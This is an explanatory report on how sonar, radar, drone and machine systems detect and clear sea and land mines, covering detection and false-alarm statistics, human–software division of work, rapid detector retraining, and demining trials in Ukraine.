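A detector's probability of detection is the share of the mines present that it reports. Its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless objects that it reports as mines. Because nobody knows how many harmless objects lie on a stretch of seabed, some researchers instead count false alarms per image or per square kilometre. Barngrover's doctoral thesis, *Automated Detection of Mine-Like Objects in Side Scan Sonar Imagery* (2014), uses the share in some chapters and a count in the rest. Two detectors with the same published "false-alarm rate" may therefore perform very differently.

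In an area with 10 mines and 1,000 mine-like rocks, a detector with a 90% probability of detection and a 5% false-alarm rate would report nine mines and 50 rocks. Only about 15% of these 59 contacts would be mines, even though the detector correctly rejects 95% of the rocks, because there are 100 rocks for every mine. If the area held 100 mines and the same rocks, the detector would report 90 mines and 50 rocks. If it held no mines, the team would still have 50 rocks to inspect.

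Raising the threshold shortens the list but leaves more mines off it. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the probability of detection against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. Changing the threshold moves the operator to another point on the curve, but raising the curve itself takes a better detector.

The table below extends the example. It assumes that the scores of mines and rocks follow two bell curves of equal width and that each inspection takes half an hour. The numbers of mines are averages over many such areas.

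| Threshold | Mines on the list | Rocks on the list | Share of the list that are mines | Inspection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 8 | 19 | 30% | 13 hours |
| As in the example | 9 | 50 | 15% | 30 hours |
| Loose | 9.5 | 100 | 9% | 55 hours |
| Very loose | 9.9 | 274 | 3% | 142 hours |

Compared with the strict threshold, the one in the example finds one more mine and takes about 17 more hours of work. The very loose threshold finds, on average, another 0.9 of a mine but takes a further 112 hours. A rock on the list adds half an hour of work, but a mine left off the list is not inspected and stays where it is. Whoever sets the threshold is therefore deciding how much risk to accept to save time, even if it looks like a technical adjustment.

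A team can also use change detection to reduce the number of rocks it has to consider. Surveyors map the bottom in peacetime and compare the map with a new survey after a mining threat. *Development of a Human Performance Model as a Baseline* (Barrett, 2008) describes this as a way to protect ports. If the old survey shows 900 of the 1,000 rocks, the detector in the example would list nine mines and only five rocks. But someone must have surveyed the water before the mines went in, and the positions in the two surveys must match closely enough to tell an old rock from a new object beside it.

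### People against software

To judge automatic target recognition (ATR), we need to know how well people do without it. In one experiment, ten people examined real sonar images of 234 man-made mine-like objects and 105 pieces of natural clutter. The researchers averaged the participants' results into a single ROC curve and compared an algorithm with it. Mine-like objects outnumbered clutter by more than two to one, whereas on most seabeds clutter is more common. The ratio does not by itself alter an ROC curve, but people may behave differently when two images in three show a target than when they have to look through hundreds to find one.

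An average also hides differences between people. Barrett, a US Navy lieutenant, gave volunteers ten pairs of side-scan images, each with an old view and a new one that contained two extra objects. The pairs varied in clutter, sonar height and track direction. A statistical model that used only these physical conditions predicted the results roughly, but its predictions improved greatly when Barrett added each participant's identity and the order in which they saw the images. The volunteers represented the general population, so trained sonar operators may differ less from one another. Still, mine-warfare planners often account for the equipment and the seabed but not for the individual operator.

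Software did better in later comparisons. In *On the Use of Tiny Convolutional Neural Networks for Human-Expert-Level Classification Performance* (2021), David Williams reported that small neural networks matched and sometimes beat a human expert at classifying synthetic aperture sonar images from several environments. The networks had a thousand to a million times fewer adjustable parameters than usual, which suited them to the limited computers on AUVs and the shortage of training images.

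*Binary classification of mine-like-objects within side scan sonar images* (Chacko and Grabert, 2024) compares a neural network with an experienced operator. The network needed a fraction of a second per image but raised more false alarms than the operator. It may be a worse detector, or it may just have used a looser threshold. Only a full ROC curve would show which.

The tiny networks no longer represent the best available software. In *Improved Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Sonar Imagery*, Moore, Hurt and Malof (2026) trained 14 larger networks, along with the tiny one and another from earlier research. They used cut-outs from three parts of the world and tested each network on a region left out of its training data. They measured average precision, which is roughly the share of reported objects that are real targets, averaged over all thresholds from strict to loose.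 The best network scored 89.5 out of 100 and the tiny one 55.4. The best network had 58 million parameters, while one with 303 million scored 67, so size alone did not determine the result. Training first on ordinary photographs raised the average precision of every large network.

Moore and colleagues did not test people. If the tiny network was as good as an expert, the larger ones should now be much better than one, but the two sets of results came from different images, so they can't be compared to find out how much better. The team also chose some training settings by their scores on the same three regions, which tends to inflate a network's results.

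The ratio of harmless objects to targets in the test matters even more. Moore and colleagues used about 30 harmless objects to seven targets in each region. At that ratio, 81% of the reports from the detector in the rock example would be correct, compared with 15% if there were a hundred rocks to each mine. A detector with an average precision of nearly 90 in the test could therefore report mostly rocks when used at sea.

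Side-scan researchers have far fewer images. In *Mine-JEPA*, Kwon, Choi and colleagues (2026) used a public set of 1,170 images. Only 304 of these contained labelled objects, 668 in all. Their network first learned the general look of sonar images from about 153,000 unlabelled patches, then learned from the labelled images. It recognised about 91% of mine-like contacts, against 88% for a network trained on 1.7 billion non-sonar images. A version with a quarter of the parameters did just as well, which would help on a small vehicle.

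The test behind these figures contained 86 patches, so classifying one contact differently changes the result by at least a percentage point. People had also marked the objects beforehand, so the network only had to classify them. It was weaker on harmless objects on the bottom. When it had to separate these from both mine-like contacts and empty seabed, it scored 0.73 for them on the F1 scale, which combines missed objects and false reports and has a maximum of 1. It had scored 0.935 when it only had to decide between mine and no mine. Harmless objects make up most of a contact list, so the lower score may be a better guide to its performance in an operator's daily work.

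### Dividing the images

Software and people can also share the work of examining the images. Williams, Couillard and Dugelay (2014), in *On human perception and automatic target recognition*, tested several ways of dividing this work, using human operators and images from a real mine search at sea. For each, they measured recognition against the operators' effort. This is a fairer comparison than accuracy alone, because a navy can usually find more mines by having more people look at every image. They concluded that existing systems could adopt such methods cheaply and perhaps gain a good deal.

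Suppose the software lists every image over the strict threshold in the table above, discards every image under the very loose one, and leaves the rest to a person. That person would look at about 257 images instead of 1,010. If they recognised 90% of the mines in that group and wrongly accepted 5% of the rocks, the final list would hold 9.7 mines on average and just over 30 rocks, compared with nine mines and 50 rocks for the software alone.

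However, the software could not clearly classify these images, and a person may not do much better. If the person recognised 60% of those mines and accepted 20% of the rocks, the list would hold 9.1 mines and about 70 rocks. The operator's review would then add 20 inspections for almost no benefit. Human review helps only if people and software tend to make different mistakes.

The type of seabed may predict where operators and software make different mistakes. In *Human-in-the-loop for autonomous underwater threat recognition*, Lopera Tellez (2019) divided images from exercises off Belgium by the difficulty of the ground, measured by lacunarity, which describes how unevenly gaps are spread through a texture. The resulting map determined which images went to operators and which to software. A second study, *Underwater threat recognition* (Lopera Tellez, 2019), also sorted the images by sharpness,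 with pixels of up to five centimetres, five to 10, and larger. Both studies concluded that software could add to what operators achieved and that operators were still worth including. Dividing the images by ground also lets a planner with a seabed map estimate the operators' workload before the survey starts.

Software can also filter images before anyone looks at them. R&D World's *Computer scientists speed up mine detection* (2015) describes Barngrover's test of this with six people and 450 sonar images of San Diego Bay, where researchers had placed 150 inert mines. The filter was a chain of simple classifiers, each meant to keep 99.5% of the mines and let through half of the false alarms. If their errors were independent, ten in a row would keep 95% of the mines and let through about one false alarm in a thousand.

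Six people first viewed unfiltered sonar images, then small cut-outs that software had flagged. They saw 3,400 cut-outs for a fifth of a second each, about 11 minutes in total, while a headset recorded the brain activity that showed when something had caught their attention. All six did better with filtering than without it, and some also did better than the software alone.

The filter may not account for all of the improvement. Everyone saw the unfiltered images first, so they had had practice by the time they reached the cut-outs. The cut-outs also came from places the software had already flagged, whereas a mine could be almost anywhere in the unfiltered pictures, each about a sixteenth of a sonar image. Showing people where to look could explain part of the improvement. When the filter left too few harmless pictures, Barngrover had to add some back to keep mines rare in the sequence,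 which uses up some of the time that filtering saves.

Telling operators why the software has flagged something seems to help less. *AI Explainability and Acceptance* (2024) describes tests in which operators classified synthetic aperture images with different amounts of assistance, from none to ATR with heat maps, which highlight the pixels that most influenced the software's answer. The heat maps slowed the operators down without improving their classifications, yet half of the operators saw some use in them. A navy that chose its displays based on operators' preferences could therefore slow their work.

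### Why difficult seabeds confuse the software

Automatic target recognition (ATR) looks for a bright echo with a dark shadow of about the right shape. Sand ripples, which produce rows of bright and dark bands, and boulders, which cast shadows, can cause false alarms or hide a real mine. Guerneve and colleagues list other causes of error: marine growth and currents change a mine's appearance, errors in the vehicle's estimated position can stretch or shrink an object in the image, and other equipment in the water can leave false marks.

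The problem gets worse when developers train the software on images of easier seabeds. The US Navy SBIR research call *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments* states that existing ATR was built for uniform seabeds with little marine life and can't separate targets from the clutter that marine life creates. A Canadian test illustrates the problem. Researchers at DRDC Atlantic, a defence laboratory, trained their software on 654 sonar files from Australia and then ran it on a larger set without knowing where the objects were. The files included dense clutter and sand ripples, and the detection rate was low. The laboratory reported this in 2013, before current neural networks, but withholding the objects' locations is still the right way to run such a test.

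Pailhas and colleagues compared two detectors on sonar data that MUSCLE collected during CMRE's 2022 trials off Portugal. The older one found 28% of the targets. The newer one, which searched the whole image with eight neural networks, gave 56% of them a score above 0.5. The team ran it after the dives because the vehicle's processor could not handle all eight networks while forming the sonar images. The comparison does not include false-alarm figures, so a looser threshold might account for part of the gain.

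The better detector missed 44% of the targets in that test. Two independent passes at that rate would miss 19% of the mines, and two passes with the older detector would miss about half.

CMRE also tried software that estimates the quality of the image around each contact. It ran on MUSCLE in real time, though not as part of the main detection chain. Discarding contacts from poor images cut false alarms by about 20% but also slightly reduced correct classifications. In the rock example, that would take ten rocks off the list. But a poor image is weak evidence that the seabed is clear. If a team discards contacts from an area with poor images, it needs to count that area as unsearched, or the residual-risk map will understate the risk.

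The same software estimated each object's shape. It was right for 64% of the Mantas, which are mines shaped like a cone with the top cut off, and 48% of the Rockans, which are flatter and wedge-shaped. An operator might use these estimates to decide which contacts to inspect first, but they are not nearly accurate enough to identify an object.

### Project AMMO

Software trained on one seabed needs new examples before it can work well on another. In a case study by the contractor Latent AI, Alex Campbell of the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, says that the bottom of the Red Sea looks different from the seabed off Hawaii, and that opponents also change their mines and tactics.

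Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations) is the US Navy's program for updating its detectors. Engineers train a new version on recent sonar data, check its performance, shrink it to fit the vehicle's computer and load it. Slides by Captain Cameron Chen present the Navy's Mk 18 underwater vehicles as the model case. Domino Data Lab supplies the software that connects these steps. According to *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options* (Stone, 2026), the Navy can use the software to monitor how detectors perform in the field, find their failures and send out corrections.

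The project's main claimed benefit is faster updates. Updating a detector to recognise new mines used to take up to six months, and Domino says it now takes days. Domino's *Mean time to effect* (2026) explains that software updates used to wait for the vehicles' hardware maintenance, and that the project separated the two. Some of the time saved therefore comes from ending that wait rather than from faster training.

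The published figures differ in size and in what they cover:

- The Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit announced a 97% cut, from six months to a few days, after an exercise in the autumn of 2023, as Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports.
- In June 2024, Domino Data Lab (2024) claimed a cut in retraining time "from months to weeks".
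- In August 2026, Domino put retraining at six days instead of 12 months, and deployment to the vehicles at six days instead of six months.

All of these figures come from the contractor or the offices that ran the project. They are plausible, and a cut from six months to six days is indeed about 97%. But they measure how quickly a new detector reaches a vehicle, not how many more mines it then finds.

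The Navy has still kept paying for the work. It gave Domino $16.5 million in 2025, when the project was already expanding beyond mines, according to Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025). In April 2026, with the Strait of Hormuz mined, it awarded Domino another contract, worth up to $99.7 million. Thomas Robinson, Domino's chief operating officer, told Stone that vehicles trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian mines in Hormuz within a week rather than a year.

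A week is possible only if the engineers have suitable training images. Blanford and Williams, in *Understanding model fidelity for training synthetic aperture sonar image classifiers*, point out that ATR needs many different views of each target and that gathering more at sea can be prohibitively difficult. For an Iranian mine, the Navy might lay a captured example or a copy on a test range, or simulate its echo and shadow. It could also use images of the first mines found in the strait, but the old detector or a person would have to find those mines.

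### Labelling, checking and retraining

As software takes over searching the images, people increasingly label examples, set thresholds, check the contact list and decide when a detector needs retraining. Labelling alone is a large job. Haase, a Navy programme official, says in GovCIO Media's *Navy Needs Machine Learning to ‘Operate at the Wet Edge’* that software able to learn from one example or none would be ideal, but "that is not the world we live in". The developers still depend on clean, labelled data.

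If operators label a contact from the sonar image alone, the next detector will learn their mistakes as well as their correct judgements. Inspecting the contact closely with a camera gives a much more reliable label. This makes even the 50 rocks in the example useful for training, since each is a confirmed harmless object that the software wrongly flagged as a possible mine.

The inspections reveal nothing about the mines that the software missed, because nobody inspects objects that are not on the list. In the example, 950 rocks and one mine fall below the threshold. If a team trained the next detector only on inspected contacts, the training data would include many false alarms but not that mine. Inspecting a random sample of the rejected objects could reveal missed mines, but a sample of 50 would take 25 hours and have only about a 5% chance of including the mine.

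A detector retrained to recognise an Iranian mine may become worse at recognising a Russian one, so engineers have to test each new version on both old and new targets. Someone then has to choose which version goes on the vehicle and set its threshold again, because the same score may mean something different in the new version.

The most reliable way to test a detector is with targets at known positions. A team can lay inert mines on the seabed it is about to search, as the researchers did in San Diego Bay, and count how many the detector reports. This takes a boat, a crew and enough inert mines to give a meaningful percentage. With only ten, a detector that finds 80% of mines on average would still find all ten about one time in nine.

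## Finding buried mines on land

Sonar can image a mine on the seabed from tens of metres away, but no sensor can detect a landmine through soil at that distance. The sensor has to pass close above the mine, which may contain very little metal. *The Detection Problem* (Evans, Temple and Nelson, 2024) recounts that a US intelligence centre in the 1980s defined a minimum-metal mine as one with 2.46 grams of metal, about the weight of a one-cent coin. The soil around such a mine may hold nails, cartridge cases and shell fragments that contain far more metal.

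Clutter on land also includes natural objects. The manual for the US Army's first mass-produced radar-type detector, which was issued in 1944, listed stones, air pockets, tree roots, pools of water and uneven soil as causes of false signals. Deminers still struggle with all of these. A sonar operator can judge an object by the shape of its shadow, but someone with a hand-held detector usually gets only a tone and has to dig to find the cause.

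### Metal detectors and radar

A metal detector passes a changing current through a coil, which creates a changing magnetic field. The field sets up small currents in nearby metal, and a second coil picks up the field that those currents produce. The signal weakens on the way down and again on the way back. When the metal is much further from the coil than the coil is wide, doubling the distance cuts the signal to about a 64th, so deminers sweep the coil just above the ground. Some soils, such as the laterites of Southeast Asia, also produce a signal, but modern detectors can measure it on clear ground and then discount it.

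Deminers have to investigate every remaining signal. An old battlefield may produce so many signals that the detector becomes useless, and the team digs up all the topsoil instead, typically to a depth of 13 to 20 centimetres. Even where a detector works, a deminer looking for minimum-metal mines in Zimbabwe's sandy soil may clear only 25 square metres a day, according to Evans and colleagues.

Ground-penetrating radar can find objects with no metal at all. It sends radio waves into the soil and records the echoes from boundaries between materials with different electrical properties. The greater the contrast, the stronger the echo. For illustration, a flat boundary between dry sand and a plastic mine reflects roughly 7% of the wave's amplitude, while moist soil raises this to about 40%. But moisture also absorbs the wave, so radar can fail completely in saturated soil. Lower frequencies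 go deeper but show less detail, so designers have to compromise.

The strongest echo usually comes from the surface of the ground. Dry sand reflects about a third of the signal's amplitude, nearly five times as much as the plastic mine in the example. Software has to remove the surface echo without removing the mine's, which arrives less than a billionth of a second later if the mine is five centimetres down. *Ground tracking for improved landmine detection in a GPR system* (2025) identifies the surface echo as a significant source of false alarms for almost all detection software, and rough or snow-covered ground makes it harder to remove.

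Metal detectors and radar work better together. A US programme issued demining teams in Cambodia, Sri Lanka and Kosovo with a hand-held device that combines the two. Between 2006 and 2021, its metal detector gave 33.4 million signals, and the radar rejected about 95% of them. Deminers investigated the other 1.8 million and found 56,907 mines, or one for every 32 signals. Without the radar, they would have had to investigate nearly 600 signals for each of those mines.

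Like a sonar contact list, these figures do not show how many mines the radar wrongly rejected. The radar also could not find mines that the metal detector had missed, because it checked only places where the metal detector had sounded.

Some researchers are trying to detect the explosive itself, which every mine contains. *Detection of Buried Landmines in an Active Minefield Through Bioreporter-Based Optoelectronic Sensing* describes a test of bacteria that respond to DNT, a chemical associated with TNT. The researchers placed the bacterial sensors in a strip 12 metres wide and 30 metres long in an Israeli minefield, where anti-personnel mines had been in the ground for about 57 years. The test shows that the sensors can be tried in a real minefield, but the method is still far from being used routinely, as metal detectors are.

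### Searching a road from a vehicle

On roads, a vehicle can carry the radar. The US Army's Husky has a radar across its front and a V-shaped hull that deflects blasts. Rosen describes its use in Afghanistan in *Detecting Improvised Explosive Devices*. Software searched the radar data and sounded an alarm when it detected a possible mine or improvised device. The driver, who was the only crew member and could also see the data on a screen, stopped with the radar over the spot and pressed a button to mark the ground with paint for the disposal teams. Higgins (2017), in *Slow is Smooth, Smooth is Fast*, shows a second armoured vehicle, the Buffalo, waiting behind the Husky to dig up suspected devices.

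The software detects the object and makes a first attempt at classifying it. The driver decides whether to mark it, and other people identify it. *Robotic Mounted Detection System* (Hutchison, Klager and colleagues, 2010) describes a system of the same name that was meant to let an operator in another vehicle control both the Husky and its sensor. This would take the driver off the mined road but leave the decisions with people.

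A vehicle has less time to detect a mine and stop than a deminer on foot. The alarm must sound before the front wheels reach the mine. The software also needs readings from before and after the radar passes over an object, because the echo forms an arch in the data. If the radar is two metres ahead of the wheels, the vehicle has 2.4 seconds to detect the mine and stop at 3 kilometres per hour, and half a second at 15 kilometres per hour.

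False alarms also slow vehicle crews. *Landmine Detection Using Autoencoders on Multi-polarization GPR Volumetric Data* (2018) reports that the United Nations has a detection goal of 99.6%, that the US Army allows one false alarm per 1.25 square metres, and that no existing system met these criteria. On a road three metres wide, the Army's limit would mean 2,400 false alarms per kilometre. Rosen describes a test in which one vehicle radar found nearly all the targets with one false alarm per 1,000 square metres, or three per kilometre on a road that wide. A second radar found about 40% of the targets at the same false-alarm rate.

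The Husky's false-alarm rate was higher in Afghanistan than in American tests, and Rosen's institute was still looking for the reason. Nearby jammers, which troops use to block the radio signals that set off bombs, can also add noise to the radar data. In tests, the Husky's body shielded most of the radar from a jammer following behind, and analysts worked out how far apart the two had to be.

Differences in soil, targets and burial depth make it hard to compare systems tested in different places. Malof, Reichman and colleagues (2018), in *A Large-Scale Multi-Institutional Evaluation of Advanced Discrimination Algorithms for Buried Threat Detection*, partly avoided this problem by running software from five institutions on one large data set from a vehicle-mounted radar. They noted that such comparisons were rare. They also used this data to develop the software, so it may perform worse on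 an unfamiliar road.

Despite billions of dollars spent on detection technology, American forces were still finding only about half of improvised bombs before they exploded, according to assessments from 2011 and 2012 cited by Evans and colleagues. The outgoing head of the Pentagon's counter-bomb organisation said in 2011 that the best detectors were dogs with handlers, local informants and the eyes of trained soldiers.

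### Searching from the air

A drone can search a minefield without setting anything off, and it suits the way armies now lay many of their mines. Paul Heslop, who heads the UN Mine Action Service in Ukraine, says that artillery, rockets, helicopters and drones lay most of the mines there (de Bray, 2026, *Deminers race to keep up with military technology*). Such mines usually lie on the surface at first, where a camera can see them. Some are too dangerous to approach on foot, such as the POM-3, which has a seismic probe that detects movement (Hewitson and Timtchenko, 2026, *Ukraine Rethinks Mine Clearance for a New Age*).

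Each airborne sensor has its own limits:

- **Ordinary cameras** show mines on the surface, but grass, soil and leaves soon hide them. To photograph plastic mines the size of a mobile phone, drones have to fly at only 10 or 20 metres, according to Binghamton University, whose researchers describe the method as a first pass for finding suspect areas.
- **Thermal cameras** can show a shallow mine because it warms and cools at a different rate from the soil. Around dawn and dusk the difference disappears.
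- **Magnetometers** measure how iron and steel distort the Earth's magnetic field. The distortion from a small object falls to an eighth when the distance doubles, so the drone still has to fly low. Plastic has no such effect.
- **Hyperspectral cameras** record many narrow bands of colour, which can separate green plastic from green leaves, but only on the surface.

*Optimizing Detection Reliability in Safety-Critical Computer Vision* uses 2,700 thermal images of mines at depths of up to 10 centimetres in a plot 10 metres square. All the images come from flights on sunny, cloudless days between five and six in the afternoon, at heights of one to 10 metres. A detector that performs well on these images might be useful only in that weather and at that time of day.

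A fairer test needs ground that has had time to settle and many kinds of target. In June 2023, researchers laid about 143 inert mines, bombs and other devices at an Oklahoma State University test site, some on the surface, some half buried and some fully buried. *A UAV-Based VNIR Hyperspectral Benchmark Dataset for Landmine and UXO Detection* (2025) reports that plants later grew over some of the surface mines, rain flooded several objects, and some of the buried ones came back to the surface.

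*A Comparative Evaluation of UAV-Based Remote Sensing and Geophysical Techniques* (2026) compares nine types of sensor on a seeded minefield, using 34 datasets. Ordinary colour photographs showed 94.8% of the surface targets, the best result of any sensor. But only 45.4% of targets were distinctive enough to identify from the photographs, so a person might see that something was there without being able to tell what it was.

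Hand-held metal detectors and magnetometers found more than 95% of the buried items containing iron but less than 10% of the plastic ones. Only radar found buried plastic with any success, detecting 55.6% from a cart on the ground. Mounting the radar on a drone keeps people out of the minefield, but it reduced detection to 18.2%.

*Human-in-the-Loop Signature Bootstrapping for UAV Hyperspectral PFM-1 Mine Detection* (2026), a smaller evaluation, measured how much checking a person has to do. Software flags places in hyperspectral images that may contain a PFM-1, a small plastic mine scattered by aircraft and rockets, and a person reviews them. Finding all seven mines took nine, 22 or 38 checks, depending on the search method. Seven mines are too few to predict how many mines each method would find in a real minefield or how many checks it would take. *Benchmarking Deep Learning and Statistical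 Target Detection Methods for PFM-1 Landmine Detection* (2026) reports high overall scores for this kind of search but recommends tests that focus on the share of flagged places that do contain a mine.

### Trials and routine use in Ukraine

Ukraine has more than 132,000 square kilometres of land that may contain mines or other explosives. Its military cleared 1,347 hectares in September 2026 (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine demines over 1,300 hectares in September*). At that rate, the military alone would need about 800 years to clear all the suspected land.

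Much of this land probably contains no mines. The charity Norwegian People's Aid surveyed more than 1,100 square kilometres of Ukraine between 2022 and 2025 and mapped about 51 square kilometres, less than 5%, as hazardous. Surveys that identify mine-free land can therefore return far more of it to use than digging for mines can.

The UN Development Programme tested drones for this work in May 2024. *Phase II Testing of UAV/Sensor Systems* (Crowther and Shepel, 2024) describes how seven organisations searched 1.44 hectares containing 27 real mines and other munitions with the explosive removed. One team, using cameras and a magnetometer, found 71% of the metal items and 67% of the buried ones. Another, using only cameras, found 78% of the surface items and 62% of the plastic ones. No team could reliably find buried plastic mines.

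The published percentages are consistent with nine buried items and 18 on the surface, so 67% of the buried items would be six. By the same calculation, the team that used only cameras found 16 items, two of them buried. The organisers had laid everything the day before, and Crowther and Shepel think that fresh earth or dead plants revealed some of the buried items. A mine buried two years earlier would not show these signs on camera.

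The test range also held so much scrap that it affected the false-alarm figures. A second area covered 5.75 hectares, held only six items, and was meant to measure false alarms on mostly empty land. Equipment faults, wind and wartime flight bans kept four of the seven teams from searching it. One of the other three teams found the only PFM-1 there, using sensors and object-recognition software.

Norwegian People's Aid has used image-recognition software called SpotlightAI in its regular surveys since December 2023. *AI and Non-Technical Survey*, by Htut, describes how a drone photographs an area and the software marks possible munitions on the surface and records their coordinates. A person then labels each mark confirmed or suspect, or deletes it. Survey staff use these points, along with interviews and other evidence, to draw the boundary of a hazardous area. By October 2025, the charity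 had processed more than a million images and confirmed over 17,625 points.

The charity also compared two survey teams for six weeks in 2025:

| | Without the software | With the software |
|---|---|---|
| Total work | 323.5 person-hours | 326 person-hours |
| Villages or sites covered | 11 | 4 |
| Area covered | 109 hectares | 80 hectares |
| Flying drones | 13.5 person-hours | 27 person-hours |
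| Analysing drone images | 44.5 person-hours | 46 person-hours |
| Hazardous area mapped | 1.9 hectares | 3.9 hectares |
| Munitions found on disposal callouts | 23 on 13 callouts | 31 on 4 callouts |

Htut uses the share of land mapped as hazardous as a proxy for accuracy. By that measure, the team with the software was 2.85 times as accurate as the other team. But the teams worked in different villages, and the one with the software may have had more heavily mined ground. Nobody searched the same land by another method to count the mines either team missed, so the comparison provides neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate.

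Both teams spent almost the same time on drone images, although the team with the software flew twice as much. If that produced about twice as many images, the software roughly halved the time spent per image, and the team used the time saved to look at more land.

In November 2026, Jasper Baur, co-founder of the company that makes SpotlightAI, said in Ukrinform's *Джаспер Баур, співзасновник компанії з гуманітарного розмінування* that the charity's study had shown 4.4 times as many detections with the software. That figure matches the ratio of munitions per callout, 7.75 with the software and 1.77 without it, but the total number found rose only from 23 to 31. Baur also said that the system had by then produced about 60,000 confirmed detections in Ukraine. This count shows how widely people use the system, but not how many munitions it misses.

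Other organisations are at earlier stages. The HALO Trust, another demining charity, is training software on drone images and has reached around 70% accuracy, according to Hiru News' *Man, machine and AI combine in battle to clear Ukraine of mines*. That figure could mean that the software finds 70% of the munitions or that 70% of its reports are correct, and the consequences for a deminer would be very different. The Ukrainian Defence Ministry has trained specialists to fly drones carrying magnetometers, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine trains demining specialists to use unique drone-mounted magnetometers*. In Britain, army engineers spent several weeks testing drone software on dozens of replica mines. ADS's *Dstl trials AI-powered drones for rapid explosives detection* (2026) reports that developers could quickly retrain the software for new threats and surroundings.

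### Flails, tillers, rollers and ploughs

Some machines work over every patch of ground, so nobody has to detect the mines first. A flail beats the soil with hammers on spinning chains. A tiller grinds it with a toothed drum, and a roller presses on it with heavy wheels to set off pressure mines. A plough pushes soil and mines aside without destroying the mines. The operator only has to steer, set the depth and speed, and make sure neighbouring passes overlap.

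That makes such machines easy to control from a distance. Ukrainian teams use remote-controlled Bozena machines built to withstand an anti-tank mine containing nine kilograms of explosive, according to Icarus Complex Magazine's *Demining Ukraine*. The HALO Trust has a remote-controlled digger that lifts contaminated earth into a grinder. Its operator sits a few metres away in a steel cage, wearing virtual-reality glasses.

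None of these machines indicates which mines it has left behind. A mine may lie too deep, a hammer may break it without exploding it, or its fuze may not respond to pressure. Hewitson and Timtchenko describe old Soviet TM-62M anti-vehicle mines with new programmable fuzes, and devices that explode after a delay or in response to magnetism. A roller can pass over such a mine without setting it off. Flails can also make more work for the people who follow, because fragments of broken mines set off metal detectors.

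The International Mine Action Standards, which demining organisations use worldwide, cover machines in standard 09.50. Each country bases its own rules on them. In Lebanon, LebMAC's *NMAS 09.50* treats machines mainly as a way to remove vegetation and prepare the ground so that people or dogs can search it faster. In low-threat areas, teams may also use a machine that reliably reaches a depth of 15 centimetres to work out how far a suspected hazard extends. People must then search and clear the ground to be confident that nothing remains.

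The amount of follow-up depends on why the machine was used and what it found. For land where a machine has met no hazard, the European agreement in NSAI's *SR CWA 15832* (2008) sets different requirements depending on whether the team was surveying, checking or clearing it. The agreement also covers cases where no follow-up is required even though the machine has met a hazard. In Ukraine's minefields, however, people with metal detectors usually follow the machine.

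A machine's measured clearance rate holds only for the soil, depth and type of mine in the test, and a very high rate is hard to prove. If a flail destroys all 50 mines on a test lane, its true rate could still be as low as 94%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that it meets the 99.6% goal, it would have to destroy about 750 mines in a row. Testers would also have to repeat the test for each kind of ground.

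The goal is easier to reach when people search the ground after the machine. If the machine destroys 90% of the mines and the people find 96% of the rest, together they remove 99.6%. As with repeated sonar passes, this assumes that their misses are independent. But a mine 25 centimetres down could escape both the flail and the metal detector.

Manual clearance can be far more thorough than a single pass with a machine. *Innovative clearance data model for demining operational data collection* reports that when a mine was missing from its expected place in a row in Zimbabwe, deminers had to dig out a square 1.1 metres wide to a depth of 20 centimetres. They then had to check with a detector down to 33 centimetres, more than twice the depth that Lebanon requires of a machine.

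### A lane for troops and a field for farmers

Soldiers breaching a minefield need a lane that lets their vehicles through before the enemy can stop them, and they accept that the lane may still contain a mine. If one anti-tank mine remains in a lane four metres wide, and the first vehicle's tracks cover a quarter of that width, the vehicle has about a one-in-four chance of hitting the mine. If it gets through, the vehicles behind can follow in its tracks at much less risk.

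Farmers plough every square metre of a field year after year, and children walk wherever they like. A mine that a column of vehicles might never touch will probably be found by accident eventually. Humanitarian deminers therefore have to make what the standards call "all reasonable effort" to find and remove every mine down to an agreed depth, and to record how they did it. Some risk remains, but far less than a commander might accept when breaching a minefield.

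Under the breaching standard, machines can do nearly all the work inside the minefield because nobody has to tell a mine from a rock. People still choose where to cross, decide when to start and judge whether the lane is safe enough to use. A more careful search could expose the troops to enemy fire for longer, so a fast machine that misses some mines may be safer.

In humanitarian demining, a machine can do the first search or prepare the ground, but its pass alone seldom justifies handing the land back. Software that finds only half of the mines scattered across a field can still help, because those may be enough to show that the field is dangerous, and deminers will look for the rest.

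The same detection rate is much more dangerous on a field with a single visible mine. If the software and the person reviewing the images both miss that mine, and local residents do not know about it, the survey team may recommend removing the site from Ukraine's national database of suspected land. Deminers would then not search the site with detectors.

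## Confirming the target, placing the charge and firing it

A disposal robot goes to one object and destroys it, while a flail or an influence sweep treats a whole strip, whatever is in it. Four decisions come before the explosion: whether the object is a mine, where to put the charge, whether the area is clear, and when to fire.

*Information Requirements for MCM and ISR Missions* (Massie, Nehme and Cummings, 2007) sets out the steps from confirming a target to firing the charge for a future control station on littoral combat ships. The operator decides whether a contact is a threat, what type of mine it is and whether the vehicle can deal with it. The vehicle places the charge by a predetermined method, so the operator does not choose where it goes. If the area is not clear, the operator orders all vehicles out before giving the command to fire. Afterwards, the operator must determine whether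 the mine is gone and, if it is not, decide whether to send another vehicle. This was a design study, so it covers what an operator would have to decide but not how well people make those decisions.

### Who decides in the systems at sea

Some disposal vehicles leave a charge at the mine and come back. Pluto Plus, an Italian vehicle that Norwegian and Spanish minehunters carry, has an arm for placing explosive charges. The pilot inspects the contact on camera, places the charge and withdraws the vehicle before the crew fires. The navy keeps the vehicle but has to allow time for its return.

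SeaFox, made by the German company Atlas Elektronik, avoids the return trip because the vehicle blows up with the mine. An operator on the ship controls it through a fibre-optic cable and watches live video, but it can also travel automatically. If the crew doubts that a contact is a mine, it can send a reusable inspection version first. The British minehunter HMS Bangor used SeaFox off Libya in 2011.

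US Navy helicopters carry a similar one-shot vehicle, which the U.S. Navy's *AN/ASQ-235 Airborne Mine Neutralization System* (2025) calls a destructor. A helicopter can carry four and launches them one at a time. The destructor travels by itself to the edge of the search area, then a sensor operator in the helicopter steers it by hand to the mine, using sonar and video sent through a fibre-optic cable. The operator must identify the mine on video before setting off the charge.

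The Navy declared this system operational in November 2016. As of its fiscal year 2025 report, DOT&E still lacked the data to determine how effective the system was, and the Navy did not intend to run the evaluation that would provide them. The office did find that the system had low reliability before its release to the fleet. The division of labour is clearly documented, but there is no independent public figure for how often it results in a destroyed mine.

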